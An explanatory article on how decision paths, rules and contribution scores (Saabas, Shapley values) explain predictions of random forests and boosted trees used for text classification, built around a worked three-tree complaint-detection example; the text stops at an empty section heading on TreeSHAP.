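# Explaining tree-ensemble text classifiers by their decision paths

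## Words, trees and forests

Text classification sorts documents into predefined categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or twenty news topics. A decision tree does this with a series of yes-or-no tests, typically on whether a document contains a particular word. A tree ensemble combines many trees into one classifier, and the random forest is the best-known kind. In each tree, a document follows a single route, called its decision path, from the first test to a final value. A program can print this path exactly, which makes it an obvious starting point for a local explanation, which explains one prediction rather than the behaviour of the whole model.

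How much the decision paths explain depends on what their tests check, how the training algorithm chose those tests, and how the ensemble combines the trees' outputs into one prediction.

### Text as a table of words

A tree takes its input as a table, with one row for each document and one column for each feature. The standard way to build the table is the bag-of-words. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, define column *i* as the number of times the *i*-th word of the vocabulary occurs in the document. A simpler version records only whether the word occurs, as 1 or 0. Both versions discard word order, so "The food was good, not the service" and "The service was good, not the food" produce identical rows, even though the first praises the food and the second praises the service.

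In *The Text Classification Pipeline*, Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) list this neglect of order and context among the drawbacks of conventional methods. A partial remedy is to add columns for short word sequences (n-grams), so that "not good" gets its own column, but this makes the table very wide. The table in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), which concerns reports of software faults, has 20,000 columns for sequences of one to three words, even though it excludes terms that occur in fewer than five reports or in more than three quarters of them.

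Many systems then reweight the counts by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that few documents contain. Janicijevic (2026), in *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, gives a common version of the formula:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × (log((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1)

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. With natural logarithms and 1,000 messages, each occurrence of a word has a weight of 2.61 if the word appears in 200 messages, 1.91 if it appears in 400, and exactly 1 if it appears in all of them.

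This weighting alone doesn't change how a tree splits the texts, because a tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, and multiplying a whole column by a constant only moves the threshold. The splits change only if the program also does something else, such as scaling every row to the same length, as many programs do.

A newer alternative is the embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Trees can use embeddings as easily as word counts, but the individual numbers have no plain meaning.

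### Growing one tree

Suppose a company wants to pick out the complaints among its incoming messages. (All figures in this example are invented.) The training algorithm starts with every training message in one place, the root of the tree, and looks for the split, or test, that best separates complaints from the rest. "Best" needs a measure, and a common one is Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

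where p_k is the share of documents at that point belonging to class k. It equals the chance of mislabelling a randomly picked document if one drew its label at random in proportion to those shares. A group with only one class has an impurity of 0. With two classes, the maximum is 0.5, for an even mix.

Suppose 53% of the messages at the root are complaints, so the impurity there is 1 − 0.53² − 0.47² = 0.498. One candidate split tests for the word "thanks". The 40% of messages that contain it are one-fifth complaints, so their impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. The 60% without it are three-quarters complaints, so their impurity is 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. The average impurity after the split, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.353. The split therefore lowers impurity by 0.145.

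The algorithm repeats this calculation for every candidate word, keeps the split with the largest reduction, and then treats each of the two groups in the same way. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one class, when no split gives a further reduction, or when it reaches a limit the user has set. The final groups are called leaves, and the value of a leaf is the share of complaints among its training messages.

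Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, describe this procedure as greedy. It takes the best split available at each point, without checking whether a weaker first split would have led to a better tree. Single trees also tend to overfit, meaning they fit accidents of their training data that new documents do not share. Training on a somewhat different set of messages can produce a quite different tree.

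### From trees to a forest

The random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in its usual form in 2001, benefits from this instability. It grows many trees and makes them differ in two ways.

The first source of randomness is the bootstrap sample. Each tree gets its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original and equal to it in size, so some documents appear several times and roughly 37% do not appear at all. Growing trees on such samples and combining them is called bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". The second source is feature sampling, which limits each split to a random subset of the features. Corak, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches*, use the customary subset size, the square root of the number of features. With their 5,000 terms, each split considers about 70, and any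 given word has a 1.4% chance of being among them. Even a very informative word is usually unavailable, so the trees use a wide range of others.

The trees still overfit, but in different ways. *Ensemble methods*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, explains that this helps because some of the errors cancel when the trees' predictions are averaged. Janicijevic's experiment on Slovenian prose shows the effect. It uses macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of documents given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of documents in the class that get the label), then averages over the classes. The forest scored 1.00 on the sentences it was trained on and still reached 0.947 on sentences it had not seen.

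Here is the company's forest, reduced to three trees. Each value is the probability of a complaint.

| Tree | Value at the root | Tests | Value at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | no "good" | 0.6 |
| | | "good" and "not" | 0.9 |
| | | "good", no "not" | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | "refund" | 0.9 |
| | | no "refund", but "not" | 0.6 |
| | | no "refund", no "not" | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.53 | "thanks" | 0.2 |
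| | | no "thanks" | 0.75 |

The root values differ slightly because each tree was trained on its own sample. In tree 1, half of the messages contain "good". The value for these messages is 0.5, and the test for "not" then splits them evenly. In tree 2, 20% of the messages contain "refund". The value for the other 80% is 0.45, and the test for "not" splits those evenly too.

The first split in Tree 1, on "good", lowers impurity by only 0.005, while the split on "not" below it lowers impurity by 0.32. A greedy algorithm would choose such a weak first split only if the random subset of words contained nothing better. The word "good" becomes useful when combined with "not", which makes it harder to say how much each word matters.

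The message "Not good, thanks" contains "good" and "not", so tree 1 gives it 0.9. It lacks "refund" and contains "not", so tree 2 gives it 0.6. It contains "thanks", so tree 3 gives it 0.2.

### Averaging, voting and boosting

The forest can combine these values in two ways. Averaging gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.567, which exceeds one half, so the forest labels the message a complaint. Majority voting counts the more probable class from each tree, which also gives complaint, by two votes to one.

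The two rules agree here, but they can disagree. The trees give "Thanks, but it does not work" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The vote is again two to one for complaint, but the average is 0.467, so averaging classifies the text as no complaint. Voting ignores how far each value lies from one half, so an explanation that weighs the trees by their probabilities will misdescribe a forest that counts votes.

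Breiman's original forest used votes, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' predicted probabilities. A published description may not match the rule the program applied. Corak and colleagues, for example, give the formula for a majority vote but list scikit-learn as their software. In many forests the difference is small, because users let the trees grow until nearly every leaf contains a single class. Such a leaf gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the average is nearly the same as the share of votes.

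Boosting is the other main way to build a tree ensemble, and XGBoost is a popular program for it. XGBoost grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, rather than growing them independently. It then adds up the trees' outputs and converts the sum into a probability. A leaf in a boosted tree therefore holds a correction to a running total, so it can't be read on its own as a share of complaints.

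### Tree ensembles on text in 2025 and 2026

In recent research on text, tree ensembles mostly serve as baselines for language models. The bug-report experiment compares a forest of 500 trees and a boosted ensemble of 200 with large language models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the task. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) makes a similar comparison on messages from patients. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) includes XGBoost on both word features and embeddings. In *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), on mental-health text, XGBoost provides "a strong, interpretable reference point". These papers don't show how many companies use forests to classify their mail. Haddouchi and Berrado cite a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a data-science platform, in which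 decision trees and random forests ranked just behind linear and logistic regression among the most used algorithms, but the survey covers data of every kind.

Tree ensembles have a mostly poor record of accuracy on text. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets, including news, scientific abstracts and reviews. The random forest scored below a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, on all 22 datasets. It scored below RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, on 21. Average macro-F1 was about 69% for the forest, 75% for the linear machine, 83% for RoBERTa and 86% for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the forest's low scores, since Cunha and colleagues searched over the number of trees and the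 size of the feature subset. A more plausible reason is that evidence in text tends to be spread thinly over many words, and a path tests only some of them, while a linear model adds up the evidence from all of them.

The forest is also slower than the linear model. On one collection of computer-science publications, training and testing took 17 minutes for the forest, two for the linear model, 39 for RoBERTa and almost five hours for Llama 3.1.

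Smaller comparisons show the same pattern. On 5,000 film reviews, *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) reports accuracies of 83.0% for a random forest, 85.4% for logistic regression (another linear method) and 89.0% for BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. The baselines in *ACT* (2025) also show that an ensemble scores higher than a single small tree. On three datasets, the single tree scores 78.8, 92.7 and 92.8; XGBoost scores 83.0, 96.3 and 96.8; and BERT scores 90.3, 99.5 and 98.4.

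One recent result seems to contradict all this. Corak and colleagues report 99% accuracy for a forest on Amazon food reviews, slightly ahead of their best neural network. They first balanced the classes by copying reviews from the rarer ones, which increased the smallest class from 6,012 reviews to 356,823, or about 59 copies of each. The test set is a fifth of this enlarged collection, so copies of the same review evidently fell into both training and test data, and a deep tree that has memorised a review will classify its copy correctly. The smaller balanced subsets used as a check contain copies too. On the original data, the forest reached 91%, logistic regression 93% and the neural network 97.8%. Even the 91% makes the forest look better than it is, because 90% of those reviews are positive and a program that always answered "positive" would have done nearly as well.

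Forests do sometimes outperform transformers, the family of models to which BERT belongs. Proboszcz and Cichosz tested how well classifiers could decide which abstracts belonged in 15 systematic reviews of drugs. Each review had between 284 and 2,745 abstracts, of which sometimes only 2% were relevant. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when relevant abstracts are ranked above the others. A tuned forest on bag-of-words averaged 0.55, while naive Bayes (a simple method based on word frequencies) and fine-tuned transformers both averaged 0.5. Large language models given a few examples in their prompts came close to 0.5, though these were small or older models.

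Janicijevic's forest also scored highest, with a macro-F1 of 0.976 on the full set of 9,253 sentences, against 0.932 for a linear support vector machine. But the style labels in that experiment came from if-then rules about words and grammatical relations. A tree is itself a set of if-then rules, so trees would be expected to do well on this task.

People choosing a text classifier today would therefore seldom pick a forest for accuracy alone. A better reason is to see how it reached its answers, provided that its decision paths really show this.

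### Four questions about one prediction

Haddouchi and Berrado point out that the procedure for building a forest is easy to understand, but the field regards the finished model as a black box because it consists of so many deep trees. Even in the three-tree forest, which is small enough to read in full, a request to "explain" the label on "Not good, thanks" could mean at least four things.

What did the model compute? The answer is three paths, three values and their average, and it is complete and exact.

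Removing "not" from the message changes the three values to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and lowers the average from 0.567 to 0.2. Removing only "thanks" raises the average to 0.75. The original paths do not contain these numbers, which come from branches that the message never took. Contribution scores, which credit each word with part of the result, are one attempt to show what the result depends on.

Tree 3 gives 0.2 to messages with "thanks" because four out of five such messages in its sample were not complaints. This may be because customers who write "thanks" are mostly content, or because the employees who labelled the messages were lenient with polite ones, but we can't tell which from the tree.

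The next document, "Thanks for nothing", contains none of the words "good", "refund" and "not". The trees score it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.367, so the forest classifies it as no complaint. Someone who had studied only the paths of "Not good, thanks" would have had little basis for predicting this.

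## The path one document takes through a tree

To extract a decision path, a program repeats the tree's calculation, starting at the root. At each node, it looks up the document's value in the column that the node tests, then follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf. Along the way, it records each node's test, the branch taken, and the share of each class among the training documents that reached that node.

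A trained tree holds this information, and scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* shows how to read it. The library numbers the nodes and keeps parallel lists of their features, thresholds, branches and class shares. `decision_path` returns a table with one row per document and one column per node, marking the nodes each document passed through. `apply` returns the leaf each document reached. The worked example sorts iris flowers into three species with a tree of five nodes. The first test flower has a petal 2.4 cm wide, above the root's threshold of 0.8, and 5.1 cm long, above the next threshold of 4.95. Along this path, the share of the third species rises from 36.6% to 54.7%, and then to 97.4% at the leaf.

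The shares are calculated from the tree's training sample, which in a random forest is its bootstrap sample. If the user gave a rare class extra weight, the shares include that weight.

For "Not good, thanks", the company's three trees give these paths, with the share of complaints at each node:

| Tree | Path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 → contains "good" → 0.5 → contains "not" → 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.54 → no "refund" → 0.45 → contains "not" → 0.6 |
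| 3 | 0.53 → contains "thanks" → 0.2 |

### Reading a path as a rule

Each path is also a rule whose conditions must all hold (a conjunction). In tree 1, the rule is that if a message contains both "good" and "not", the probability of a complaint is 0.9. Every message that meets both conditions gets this value, whatever else it contains. "Not bad at all, really good" therefore also gets 0.9, which is wrong for the message, but the rule still describes the tree's output exactly.

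Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac (2020), in *Succinct Explanations with Cascading Decision Trees*, turn this guarantee into a definition. They treat an explanation as a list of features, and call it valid if one can change every feature outside the list, in any way at all, without changing the model's answer. For a document x with yes-or-no features, let E be a row of ones and zeros that marks the listed features. The explanation is valid when

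M(x) = M(E × x + (1 − E) × z) for every possible row z

so the model M must give the same answer when the listed features keep their values from x and all the others come from z. The features on a decision path always pass this test, because the tree reads no others on the way to that leaf, though some of the conditions may be redundant. The same holds for a forest if one pools the paths. Any message that contains "good", "not" and "thanks" but lacks "refund" gets 0.567 from the company's forest.

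Using paths as rules for text is an old idea. In the IBM patent *Decision-tree-based symbolic rule induction system for text categorization*, Johnson, Oles and Zhang describe a system that grows one tree per category and converts it into rules. One example rule puts a document in the category "acq" if "share" occurs more than three times, "year" at most once and "acquire" more than twice. They wanted rules because people can read and edit them, and can write extra ones for categories that lack training examples.

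Since most text trees contain dozens or hundreds of tests, the IBM system also simplifies the rules. It drops a condition when the branch not taken leads straight to a leaf of the same category. In tree 2, this shortens "no 'refund', but 'not'" to "not". Together with the rule for "refund", the shorter rule labels every message as tree 2 does. But it omits the test for "refund", so it is no longer a full record of what the tree computed. On e-mail to a large bank, sorted into nine categories, the system's rules reached 92.8% precision and 86.1% recall after the developers had merged some easily confused categories.

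### Conditions on missing words

Only one of the five steps in the table concerns a word that the message lacks. In larger text trees, most steps concern absent words, because most words are rare. Suppose a path tests 20 words, each found in 5% of documents. A document contains on average 20 × 0.05 = 1 of these words, so about 19 of the 20 steps are absent-word conditions. If the words occur independently, 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of documents would contain none of them and get a path that mentions no word from their own text.

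This calculation treats the 20 words as a fixed list, whereas in a tree each later test depends on the earlier answers. Measurements on real forests still suggest the same conclusion. In *Modeling Text with Decision Forests using Categorical-Set Splits*, Guillame-Bert, Bruch and colleagues (2020) trained forests of 500 trees on word counts. The average depth was 20.5 on a set of film reviews and 21.6 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short phrases from such reviews. The phrases have only 9.8 different words on average, so a path of average depth that tested each of those words once would still include about a dozen tests on missing words.

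The trees were also lopsided. The average tree for the Treebank was twice as deep as a balanced tree with the same number of nodes, which would have about 11 levels. Guillame-Bert and colleagues attribute this to single-word tests, which repeatedly send most of the training documents down the "no" branch.

The absence of one word usually changes the prediction little, but the absence of many can decide it. Suppose half of a group of messages are complaints, and a word occurs in 5% of the messages, 90% of which are complaints. Finding the word raises the probability of a complaint from 50% to 90%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 47.9%. If 19 such words are all missing, the probability falls to about 17%, assuming that the words occur independently within each class. Someone reading that path would see 19 conditions, none of which looks important, followed by a fairly confident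 prediction that the message is not a complaint.

Highlighting the influential words in a text is a common way to display an explanation, but it can't mark a word that isn't there. For "Thanks for nothing", the company's trees use the absence of "good", "refund" and "not" and the presence of "thanks", but highlighting would show only "thanks".

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested what happens when a class is defined by a missing word. They built 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes. In the first version, one class always contained "John" and the other always contained "James". In the second, they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked that class. They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seed and kept those with equivalent accuracy. They then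 explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and gives each word a relevance score.

When both classes contained a name, explanations from different copies were almost identical and pointed to the name. For the class without a name, the average correlation between one copy's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7. Relevance tended to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, none of which determined the class.

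The experiment covered neural networks, not trees. A decision tree could separate the same two classes with a single test, and its path would correctly give the reason as "no 'John'". This is an advantage of paths, but a display that shows only the path's words that occur in the text would leave that reason out.

### What a tf-idf threshold tests

When features are word counts, a condition such as "refund ≤ 0.5" means that the message doesn't contain "refund". If the threshold is 1.5, messages that contain the word once take the same branch as messages that don't contain it. The IBM condition that "year" occurs at most once is equivalent to a threshold of 1.5, so a document can meet it with or without the word.

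Tf-idf makes the conditions on a path harder to translate into words, at least when the program also scales each row to the same length. Suppose all the words in a message have equal weight before scaling, and the program divides each weight by the square root of the sum of their squares. A single "refund" then has the value 1/√4 = 0.5 in a message of four different words, and 1/√25 = 0.2 in a message of 25. A split at 0.3 sends the two messages down different branches, although both contain the word once. Printing the condition for the longer message as "no 'refund'" would be false, because the tree tested whether "refund" makes up a large enough part of the message.

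The tree's answer stays the same as long as each tf-idf value on the path stays on the same side of its threshold. But these values can change even if the customer doesn't edit any of the words on the path. For example, adding a paragraph about something else lowers the value of "refund", which may send the message down another branch.

Other weightings cause similar problems. *An Efficient Classification Model for Cyber Text* (Hossen, Borshon and Badrudduza, 2025) divides each word's count by the count of the document's most frequent word. A single "refund" therefore counts three times as much in a message with no repeated words as in one whose most frequent word appears three times. The paper's modified formula also adds a small amount to each word's value, the same in every document, so even a missing word has a value above zero. A program that prints paths should show the document's value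 beside the threshold, as scikit-learn's iris example does, and check the text before describing a word as present or absent.

### Words near the root

The order of words along a path, from top to bottom, does not necessarily rank them by importance, but Hossen and colleagues read it that way in decision trees that detect spam in text messages. They treat the words closest to the root as the most important and take the presence of the listed words as a sign of spam.

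The first step has some basis, because every document goes through the root, and a greedy algorithm that can choose from all the words puts the one that lowers impurity most by itself there. The case is weaker in a random forest, where the root can only use a word from its random subset. Even in a single tree, the word that helps most at the root may not matter most for a particular document. On tree 1's path for "Not good, thanks", the root word "good" changes the probability by 0.05, while "not", one level down, changes it by 0.4. These changes aren't a neutral measure of importance either, since Saabas values, which are built from them, tend to favour splits far from the root.

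The second step has no such basis, because a word's position in the tree doesn't show which class it points to. For one dataset, the list of important words looks plausible and includes "prize", "claim", "won" and "urgent". The 30-word list for the other dataset is odd and includes "opinion", "jada", "stylish", "silent" and "loveable". That dataset contains 5,971 messages, which Mishra (2022), in *SMS Phishing Dataset for Machine Learning and Pattern Recognition*, describes as 4,844 legitimate messages, 489 spam messages and 638 phishing attempts.

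Eleven of the 30, allowing for differences in spelling and word endings, appear in one message in the SMS Spam Collection, an older dataset with a copy on Hugging Face. The message asks "Your opinion about me?" and offers a numbered list of answers, such as "Lovable", "Silent" and "Stylish". It is labeled "ham", meaning legitimate.

The phishing dataset probably contains the same message, since few others would combine these words. If the message has the same label there, the tree may have used the words to recognise a legitimate message, the opposite of what the paper concludes. The share of each class on either side of each split would show whether it did, and anyone who extracts the path has these figures.

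### Testing sets of words

If single-word tests produce long runs of missing words, one remedy is to test several words at once, as Guillame-Bert and colleagues propose. Each node holds a set of words and tests whether the document contains at least one of them, for example "refund", "broken" or "late". To build the set, the algorithm draws a random sample of about a fifth of the vocabulary. It then repeatedly adds the word from the sample that most improves the split, until no further word helps.

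Guillame-Bert and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on five two-class collections of short texts. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive document scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The average rose from 0.805 for the ordinary forest to 0.898 for the forest with word sets. But boosted trees with ordinary splits already reached 0.891, so the new splits mostly corrected a weakness of random forests.

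Average depth fell from 20.5 to 11.5 on the film reviews, but only from 21.6 to 17.5 on the Treebank, where the trees also grew from 1,642 nodes to 3,499. A shorter path isn't necessarily easier to read. A "yes" at a node means that the document contains at least one word in the set, and a program can easily show which. A "no" means that it contains none of them, so one step may stand for a long list of absent words. Guillame-Bert and colleagues leave open how to assess the role of a particular word or split in such a model.

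### Shorter paths for one class

Zhang and colleagues shorten the explanation by replacing one deep tree with a series of shallow ones, which they call cascading decision trees. The method is meant for cases where people mainly need reasons for one of two classes, such as a diagnosis of disease. It first grows a tree at most three levels deep and selects the leaves where at least 80% of the training examples are positive. It then removes the positive examples in those leaves, grows another shallow tree on the remaining examples, and repeats this until a new tree has no such leaf.

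A new case goes through the trees in order. When it first reaches a positive leaf, the program labels it positive and reports only the path through that tree. In a small constructed example, the explanation for a positive result is the absence of three features in an ordinary tree but the presence of one feature in the cascade.

The shorter path is still valid in the sense defined above, because if other features changed and an earlier tree labeled the case positive instead, the result would be the same. But the path is no longer a full record of the computation, since it leaves out the earlier trees that the case went through. A negative result has no short path because it depends on every tree in the series. In the company's case, only complaints would get brief reasons.

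The experiments used three standard datasets of numerical measurements, on breast tumours, radar signals and sonar echoes. Zhang and colleagues report that positive explanations became 40.8% shorter on average, with the mean falling from 3.06 features to 1.78. Accuracy rose slightly on the first two datasets but fell from 74.3% to 66.2% on the sonar data, where the share of positive cases found also dropped, from 78% to 56%. In a further experiment, on predicting whether software would fail to build, explanations became only 5.6% shorter. None of these datasets consists of text, and the original paths were already short, so the results don't show how much a cascade would shorten paths with 20 tests.

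### Changes of majority along a path

The class shares on a path may also indicate how far to trust the tree. For "Not good, thanks", the share of complaints in tree 2 starts at 0.54, falls to 0.45, and then rises to 0.6, so the majority class changes twice. For "Thanks for nothing", the share in tree 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.6, and the majority class never changes. One might expect the steadier path to be more reliable.

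Park (2026), in *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals*, tested this idea on 36 two-class datasets, sorting paths into six patterns by how often and where the majority class changed. The differences in accuracy look large at first. Trees whose paths never switched were right 91.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for trees whose paths switched once, near the leaf.

Most of this difference comes from one class being more common than the other. The more common class usually has the majority at the start of a path, so a tree can rarely predict the rarer class without a switch. Among the paths that never switched, 20.6 million ended in the common class and about 23,000 in the rare one. When Park gave less weight to trees whose paths switched more often, average accuracy fell slightly. The share of rare-class cases that the forest found also fell by more than 0.2 percentage points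 on 30 of the 36 datasets.

His actual method compares like with like. It weights each tree by

w = P(correct | pattern, predicted class, support) / P(correct | predicted class, support)

where support is the probability that the whole forest gives to the class the tree predicts, in ten bands. A tree gets extra weight only if its pattern has done better than average among trees that predicted the same class with similar support. Park estimated these weights by cross-validation on the training data.

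With forests of 300 trees and 30 random splits of each dataset, average accuracy rose by 0.26 percentage points. The method did better than the ordinary forest on 29 datasets, equally well on two and worse on five. On Spambase, the only one of the 36 datasets made from e-mails, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which is about one more correct label per 1,000 e-mails.

The patterns differed most in accuracy where the forest was nearly evenly divided, but the most accurate one varied with the dataset, the predicted class and the level of support. A change of majority along a path is therefore not enough to conclude that the tree is unreliable. The pattern also can't show which documents in a leaf the tree has misclassified, because all of them share the same sequence of majorities.

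## Contribution scores computed from the paths

A forest of 500 trees produces 500 paths for every message, and few people would read them all. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls a printed path "unhelpful" for most models, particularly those with many trees. Contribution scores condense all the paths into one signed number per word. Computing them requires dividing the credit among words that act together, and the two best-known methods can disagree about whether a word counted for or against a complaint.

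### Crediting each step

The simplest method uses the class shares recorded along the path. Let v₀ be the share of complaints at the root, v₁ the share after the first test, and so on down to vₙ at the leaf. Then

vₙ = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

because all the values in between cancel. Each bracket is the change at one test, and the method credits it to the word tested there. If a path tests the same word twice, the word gets both changes. The total is the word's Saabas value for that tree. For a forest that averages its trees, one averages the root values and each word's changes, counting zero wherever a path doesn't test the word.

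For "Not good, thanks", the company's forest gives these values:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root (base) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.540 |
| contains "not" | +0.40 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.183 |
| contains "good" | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.017 |
| no "refund" | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.030 |
| contains "thanks" | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.110 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.567 |

The base and the four scores add up to the forest's output. The values at the intermediate nodes cancel in the sum, so the total is exact whatever those values are. An exact total is therefore not evidence that the method has divided the credit sensibly.

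The idea comes from chemistry. In *Interpretation of QSAR Models Based on Random Forest Methods* (2011), Kuz'min, Polishchuk and colleagues calculated how much each descriptor of a molecule contributes to the property that a forest predicts. With a suitable description of the structure, they could trace contributions to single atoms. In 2013, Anna Palczewska and colleagues extended the approach to classification, where each node holds the share of each class instead of an average measurement. Ando Saabas arrived at the same method independently and described it in a 2014 blog post. His package treeinterpreter applies it to scikit-learn's trees and is available from PyPI.

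Boosted trees add their outputs, so their contribution scores are also added, without dividing by the number of trees. In two-class problems the sum is usually in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so a score is not in percentage points. A score of +1 raises the probability from 50% to 73.1% if the rest of the sum is 0, but only from 95.3% to 98.2% if the rest is 3.

Unlike highlighting, contribution scores can include missing words, as in the line for "refund". When many words are missing, though, their individual scores may be too small to be listed. In the earlier example, the 19 missing words account for only 0.017 each on average, so a list of the ten largest scores might contain none of them. Adding up the scores of all missing words on one line would show their combined contribution.

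### The order of the tests

In tree 1, "not" gets eight times as much credit as "good", partly because the tree tests it second. The effect is clearer in a tree that gives 1 to messages containing four particular words and 0 to all others, with each test dividing the remaining messages evenly. For a message with all four words, the value on the path starts at 0.0625 and doubles at every step, so the Saabas values are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The last word gets eight times as much credit as the first, although all four are equally necessary. Lundberg and colleagues found this bias in trees of the same kind. They consider it particularly troubling because a greedy algorithm tends to put the most informative features near the root, where they get the least credit.

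*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small trees to show that the bias can also reverse the ranking of features. Each tree predicts a risk score from two symptoms, and each leaf contains a quarter of the patients.

| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
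| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 25 |

Model A tests fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the value rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Model B adds ten points for any patient with a cough and tests cough first. For the same patient, the value rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in model B than in model A, and more than fever does, but its score drops from 40 to 25, below fever's.

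Lundberg and colleagues call such scores inconsistent. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that learning the feature's value has at least as large an effect as before, whatever else one already knows. Learning about the cough adds 20 points in model A and 25 in model B if the fever is unknown, and 40 points in A and 45 in B if it is known. The cough's score should therefore not be lower in B than in A.

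### Averaging over every order

Shapley values remove the dependence on a single order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players of a game. In this use the features are the players and the model's output is what they share. One reveals the features of a document one at a time, credits each with the change in the model's expected output, and averages over every possible order:

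φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. Such explanations are often called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values.

In model A, each symptom adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 30. In model B, cough adds 25 or 45 points and gets 35, while fever still adds 20 or 40 and gets 30. Cough has a larger effect in model B than in model A, and its score is higher too.

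Given a definition of f(S), Shapley values are the only scores that add up to the difference between the output and the base, are consistent, and give zero to any feature that never changes f(S). But the proof does not specify how to define f(S), and different definitions lead to different scores.

One convenient definition uses information the trees already store. Where a tree tests an unknown word, the program follows both branches and weights the results by the share of training messages that took each. If only "not" is known to be in the message, tree 1 gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. It gives 0.55 with nothing known, 0.5 with only "good" known, and 0.9 with both known.

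So "good" lowers the value by 0.05 if it comes first and raises it by 0.15 if it comes after "not", an average of +0.05. The word "not" adds 0.2 or 0.4, an average of +0.3. In tree 2, the same calculation gives −0.075 for the absence of "refund" and +0.135 for "not". Tree 3 tests only one word, so "thanks" keeps its −0.33. Dividing the totals by three gives the forest's Shapley values, shown here next to the Saabas values and the change in the forest's output if one edits the message:

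| | Saabas value | Shapley value | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "not" | +0.183 | +0.145 | −0.367 if deleted |
| contains "good" | −0.017 | +0.017 | −0.100 if deleted |
| no "refund" | −0.030 | −0.025 | +0.100 if added |
| contains "thanks" | −0.110 | −0.110 | +0.183 if deleted |

The Saabas and Shapley values for "good" have opposite signs. Tree 1 tests "good" before "not", and at that point the word slightly favours the prediction that the customer is satisfied. The Saabas value includes only this step, whereas the Shapley value also includes the order in which "not" comes first and "good" completes the phrase "not good".

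### Deleting a word

The last column provides a check on the Saabas values. Deleting "good" leaves "Not, thanks", for which Tree 1 gives 0.6 instead of 0.9. The average falls from 0.567 to 0.467, and the forest no longer labels the message a complaint. Yet the Saabas value for "good" counted against a complaint, so deleting the word should have made that label more likely.

The Shapley value for "good" has the right sign but gives little idea of how much deleting the word matters. At 0.017 it is the smallest of the four, yet deleting "good" changes the label and deleting "thanks" does not. The two measures differ because deletion compares a message that contains the word with one that lacks it, while the Shapley value compares knowing that the message contains the word with not knowing whether it does. For "thanks" in tree 3, deletion compares 0.2 with 0.75, and the Shapley value compares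 0.2 with the average of 0.53. Deletion also keeps all the other words in place, while the Shapley value averages over cases in which some of them are unknown.

The way to find out what would happen if a word were missing is to delete it and run the forest again. This takes one prediction per word and needs no theory. But because the test deletes only one word at a time, it can miss words that matter. If either of two words is enough to produce the result, deleting just one has no effect, so both appear irrelevant.

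### How TreeSHAP saves time

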